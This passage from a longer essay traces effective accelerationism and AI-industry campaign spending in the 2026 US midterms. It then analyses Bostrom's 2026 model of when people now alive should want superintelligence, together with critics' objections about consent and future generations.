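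The Notes also reject transhumanism as too centred on humans, but the two views seem related, since many transhumanists would be happy to live as software and so have no allegiance to biology either. They differ mainly over personal survival. A transhumanist who uploads her mind hopes that she will still exist afterwards, while a post-humanist in Verdon's sense can be satisfied if intelligence goes on without her.

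The TESCREAL thesis is therefore more useful for showing where many of these people met than for predicting what they recommend. It groups Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, with Verdon, who wants to make that development impossible for anyone to halt.

### From memes to campaign money

Verdon designed his ideas to spread as widely as possible, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 had hoped to keep the Singularity from becoming a political issue. Verdon told Fridman that jokes and cartoons had disguised serious claims, because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog without looking foolish. Supporters, including the well-known investors Andreessen and Garry Tan, added "e/acc" to their names on social media. Andreessen named Verdon's pseudonym first among his patron saints. The investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon for an episode titled *Accelerate or Die!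 Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* (Lonsdale).

In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against "effective acceleration", saying that people cannot risk breaking things when dealing with AI. Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024 brought in a government much closer to the accelerationists. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism in his comments on the result, and other technology executives hoped for fewer rules.

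*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes an "accelerationist coalition" that began 2026 under pressure to deliver what David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser, had promised in an executive order against state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach* notes that the order went against the wishes of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that also focused on overriding state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council reported that 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

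In August 2025, investors and executives also set up Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that sought light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna also gave large sums. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* names Lonsdale as another large donor. The network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

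Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry. As The Argument explains, Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, and a few such victories probably made many politicians afraid to oppose the industry. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, opposed Leading the Future and wanted stronger safeguards. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. But they were spending faster, and by late June they had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million by groups on the industry's side, according to Fortune (2026).

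The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by October the industry's groups were changing tactics in response to hostility from voters of both parties.

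In the general election on 3 November, the most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that this was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered, and that the safety groups did very well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise found that groups in favour of acceleration struggled to turn their money into victories.

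Leading the Future could still point out that nearly all the candidates it supported in the primaries had won. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such records mean little, because a group can back dozens of candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway, and then announce a success rate of over 90%. An earlier count in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. That figure combines the two industries, and crypto spent far more than AI.

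One defeat in South Carolina is weak evidence about what voters think of fast AI, because Democrats won almost everywhere that night. Stan noted that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. The ballot measures on data centres gave clearer evidence, because voters could judge the industry without choosing a party. They rejected the data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford concluded in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that voters "hate unchecked AI", even if few had voted on that alone.

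Money from e/acc's admirers reached the campaign, but the campaign's argument differed from e/acc's. A company might support light regulation and one national set of rules simply to save money, without believing that a static civilisation will die or that AI will save people from plague and war. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though it would still need Trump's signature. Four weeks after the election, Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

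## Bostrom's 2026 case based on people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom asks how soon people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. The danger to escape is death from ageing and disease. Andreessen had counted the people who would die waiting for AI but not those AI might kill, and Bostrom includes both in one calculation.

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology to reduce existential risk, and most of what he hoped to protect lay in the distant future. In 2026 he instead took the person-affecting view, on which extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, while the people who might have lived later do not count. He had also meant to work out the best date for minimising existential risk, but he told readers of the LessWrong version that he had set this aside because the paper was already so long,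 and that he might never do it.

### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom compares humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. An operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. He prefers this to comparing the building of superintelligence with Russian roulette, as some critics do, because anyone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people who refuse superintelligence will still die, nearly all of them within a century.

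He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 - 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

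The limit is so high because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. Even a one-in-thirty chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of about 47 years, more than the 40 that people already expect. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which one LessWrong reader doubted. If only a tenth of people got it, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would face the full risk and gain nothing.

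### The death toll and the economics of growth

Yudkowsky had appealed to the daily death toll in *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. By the following year he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. If that were true, delay would cause deaths and bring no benefit. Bostrom accepts that AI might kill everyone, so he has to weigh that risk against the deaths that delay would cause.

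Economists had already done something similar with wealth. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. In a simple version of the problem, another year is worthwhile as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c),

where c is consumption, u(c) is the value of a year of life at that level of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ (delta) is the yearly risk. The left side is what a year of growth adds to each later year of life, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction.

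Suppose that growth is 8% a year and that a year of life today is worth five times a year's consumption (both numbers are invented). The planner should never start the AI if the risk of extinction is above 1.6% a year. At 1%, the planner should start it, but the best time to stop depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth shrink. If every doubling of income adds equally to well-being, with u(c) = 5 + ln c, the planner runs the AI for 37.5 years. The total risk of extinction is 31%, and people end up 20 times richer if humanity survives. If the benefits of wealth level off, with u(c) = 6 - 1/c, the planner stops after five years, with a total risk of 5%.

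Bostrom reports that Jones's planner accepts a much higher total risk if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person gains little from more money, but an extra year of healthy life is worth about as much as each year the AI puts at risk. Bostrom's own case relies mainly on longer lives, which explains why his risk limits are so high.

### How long to wait

The 97% limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the present death rate of 2.5% a year, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p the risk of a launch today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

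E(t) = (1 - exp(-m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(-m₀t) × (1 - p exp(-rt)) / m₁

years. The first part covers life before the launch. The second part is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ - m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to p*, about 18.6%. That means waiting eight months if the risk today is 20%, or 9.4 years if it is 50%. p* is about 3.4% if safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, and 69% if it removes only 1%.

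Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. A reader objected that a million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case, but under the formula, even if a successful launch ended death altogether, the 9.4-year wait would shrink only to 9.1 years. Once the gain in lifespan is very large, the best launch date depends on how likely people are to live long enough to benefit and how likely the launch is to go well.

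Bostrom then makes three changes. First, he discounts the future by 3% a year, so that 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. Second, he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Third, he gives extra years diminishing value, because ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390, and few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

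Each column of the table includes the changes made in the columns to its left. The top row follows from the paper's formulas, and the waiting times come from its tables.

| | Years of life only | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| Best wait if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
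| Best wait if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Best wait if the risk is 50% and falls by a hundredth a year | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |

The 97% figure, which attracted most of the attention, no longer holds if people discount the future at all. The best waiting times vary less when safety improves quickly. When it improves slowly, the best wait jumps from zero to 29 years and back to zero, so a small disagreement about values can change the answer completely.

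A better life after the launch favours haste, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by a tenth each year, nobody should launch at a risk above about 34%, however good that life might be. Discounting favours waiting when life is equally good before and after the launch, but it favours launching sooner when life afterwards is much better.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the version that counts only years of life, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch earlier.

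Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about seventy and later years add little. He suspects that people think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows how much old people value the time they have left, but it is very weak evidence about whether anyone would want another thousand years.

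### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have an AI with the full range of human abilities, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

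In one example, the system carries a 20% risk on the day it is ready. The risk falls to 14% in the first 3.6 months and to about 10.5% after another year, but five more years would lower it only to 8%. With the discount, the better life and the diminishing returns from the table, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the risk stops falling quickly.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can bring the system forward. Suppose it is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year. If nobody can change the date, the best time to launch is about nine months after the system is ready, at a risk of about 9.4%. If people could have the system today, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. This adds about one percentage point of risk but brings superintelligence four and a half years sooner. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about a tenth of the people now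 alive would otherwise die during those years.

Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On Ord's figures, someone who wanted to minimise existential risk would refuse the exchange, because four and a half more years of danger from war, disease and other non-AI threats would add only about 0.4 percentage points to that risk.

Like Amodei, Bostrom expects a pause to achieve more once researchers have advanced systems to study. But the length of Bostrom's pause depends largely on a timetable he made up. The best pauses in his scenarios are often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes research slows down. If fast progress lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

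Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, the tests bring the average launch forward by two years, because a system that keeps passing doesn't have to wait out a fixed pause. In another, they delay it by nearly two years and cut the average risk from 20% to 17%. Tests like these can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the system fails.

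### What happened to war and plague

Bostrom still mentions the older dangers, writing that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. But his models include such catastrophes only as a higher death rate, and AI is the only thing in them that can kill everyone at once.

Bostrom also tries doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% a year when the advanced system becomes available, as might happen if it made weapons easier to build. In the scenario above, with a 20% risk, the best pause then falls from 1.3 years to under seven months. Adding the 0.09% a year that Ord estimated for background dangers has almost no effect, shortening the 9.4-year wait by about three months.

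The danger premise has changed completely. The danger is now ageing, which is certain to kill, so Bostrom needs no forecast about nanotechnology or nuclear war. The rescue premise now depends on medicine. He gives up the arrival premise, since waiting makes AI safer in nearly all his models. But he argues that people will often die faster than the risk falls. The order premise is also weaker, because he has more hope for a deliberate pause than for changing when the technology arrives.

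In his replies to readers, Bostrom explained that the older dangers could still matter on this view because a large nuclear war or a bad engineered pandemic would be devastating for people now alive, even if humanity later recovered. In 2002 he had not counted such disasters as existential. Including them makes the danger premise easier to satisfy, but they would have to kill a great many people to rival ageing. A 1% annual chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity would add only 0.1 percentage points to the annual death rate of 2.5%.

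The new rescue premise has a weakness that the old one lacked, because people might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate fell to 0.07% as soon as the advanced system was ready, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 with a 50% risk, and from 6.3 years to 18 with an 80% risk. He also imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%. Most of them could then wait fifty years for a safer AI with the same loss of life as a wait of less than ten years would bring now.

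One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in detail. This is fair, since less powerful AI is already speeding up biology. Others asked why he had not discussed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them. Bostrom replied that existing preservation methods might be good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to build superintelligence later. If people could become safe individually and collectively, he said, he would expect the person-affecting view to favour a much slower pace.

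### How a pause might go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If it covers only some countries, AI work may move to the least careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also slowly become permanent, and people would never get the cures.

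Bostrom is least worried by a pause in which a leading company uses part of its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead of one another, which would leave little time. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry more risk of bureaucracy and misuse of power. A worldwide ban might avoid some of those problems, but strict enforcement could lead towards a totalitarian system, and weak enforcement would leave development to countries that cheated. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the machines were idle.

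One reader answered that many items on this list describe failed pauses, which nobody who wants a pause is asking for. The reader expected a real international pause to cover chips and algorithms too, and to last until there was broad agreement that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. But people can't choose a perfect pause, just as they can't choose a perfectly safe AI, so they have to consider the pause that governments would actually produce. The same standard applies to Bostrom's own plan, which needs companies to race towards a valuable system and then stop just before selling it. He accepts that nobody can simply set the date, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

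wolajacy (2026) also raised the fear of a permanent halt in a LessWrong post from 30 November, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy argued that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which progress came only from the gradual improvement of computers. The post's line "if no one builds it, everyone dies" is almost word for word what Bostrom had written in February. But if computers keep improving, the argument shows that superintelligence would be delayed, not that it would never come. A long delay would be fatal for many people now alive, though not for humanity.

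### Killing most people to extend the lives of the rest

A LessWrong reader criticized the paper's simplest model by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the rest live 1,400 years gives the same average lifespan as a gamble with a 97% risk of killing everyone. Anyone who cares only about the average should therefore regard the two as equally good. Most people would call the killing monstrous. Yet for someone who cares even slightly about future generations, Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could rebuild.

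Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He added that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also object when a policy leaves a few with enormous benefits and others dead, even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

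The reader pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models, at whatever risk remains on the launch date. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the version that counts only years of life is when the risk is still 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is a good partial answer. But it means that average life expectancy cannot settle the question, because it also matters who does what to whom, and therefore whether the people at risk have agreed to it.

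### Consent, children and future generations

Häggström's criticism centred on consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, and a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed AI launch would also kill everyone who had refused. He was shocked that Bostrom said nothing about asking people. He thought an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would find the question mad and would not accept even 1%. Bostrom could reply that people have not thought carefully about ageing, but Häggström regarded this as paternalism and did not favour paternalism that might kill everyone.

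The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection on LessWrong. Bostrom answered that one can work out what is good for a patient without taking the decision away from them. He also expected that processes far from morally ideal would settle the date of superintelligence, so he wanted to know whether people should push for an earlier or later one. These replies defend the research, but they do not explain why a discussion of when to launch should leave out the consent of eight billion people.

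Kulveit also thought that the paper counted too little of what living people want, which includes happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he had discussed children. An old woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake, and he thought these wishes would roughly cancel out. This argument works only for relatives who are all already alive. Children not yet born have no ageing grandparents to save, but their parents may already care whether they will exist. Bostrom said that the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had postponed.

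Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Bostrom's moral assumption, which ignores everyone who might live later. He thought this was "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions and that it led almost automatically to Bostrom's conclusion. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived.

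Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that it was his view all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a better theory, and he wanted to examine the parts one at a time. He also noted that governments spend far more on comforts for people now alive than on protecting distant generations. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. Another reader sided with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

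Häggström suspected Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. On this reading, Bostrom could urge speed and then, if anyone objected, say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thought Bostrom should answer for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that might never appear. The criticism of Bostrom's wording is sound, since his abstract begins with the comparison to surgery as though it held on any moral view. Bad faith is harder to show, because he states the paper's limited scope in its title, abstract and conclusions.

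The paper's restriction to people now alive may have been easier to overlook outside the AI safety forums. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract of Bostrom's paper in February. Häggström feared that Amodei would read the paper and speed up AI development even more, but by September Amodei was asking companies to slow down.

One reader used the paper's formula to test its assumption about whose lives count, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life. If they would give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

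Replacing the death rate with Ord's background risk has an even larger effect. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then wait about 30 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving would be about 96.5%, compared with 81% after waiting eight months. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch.
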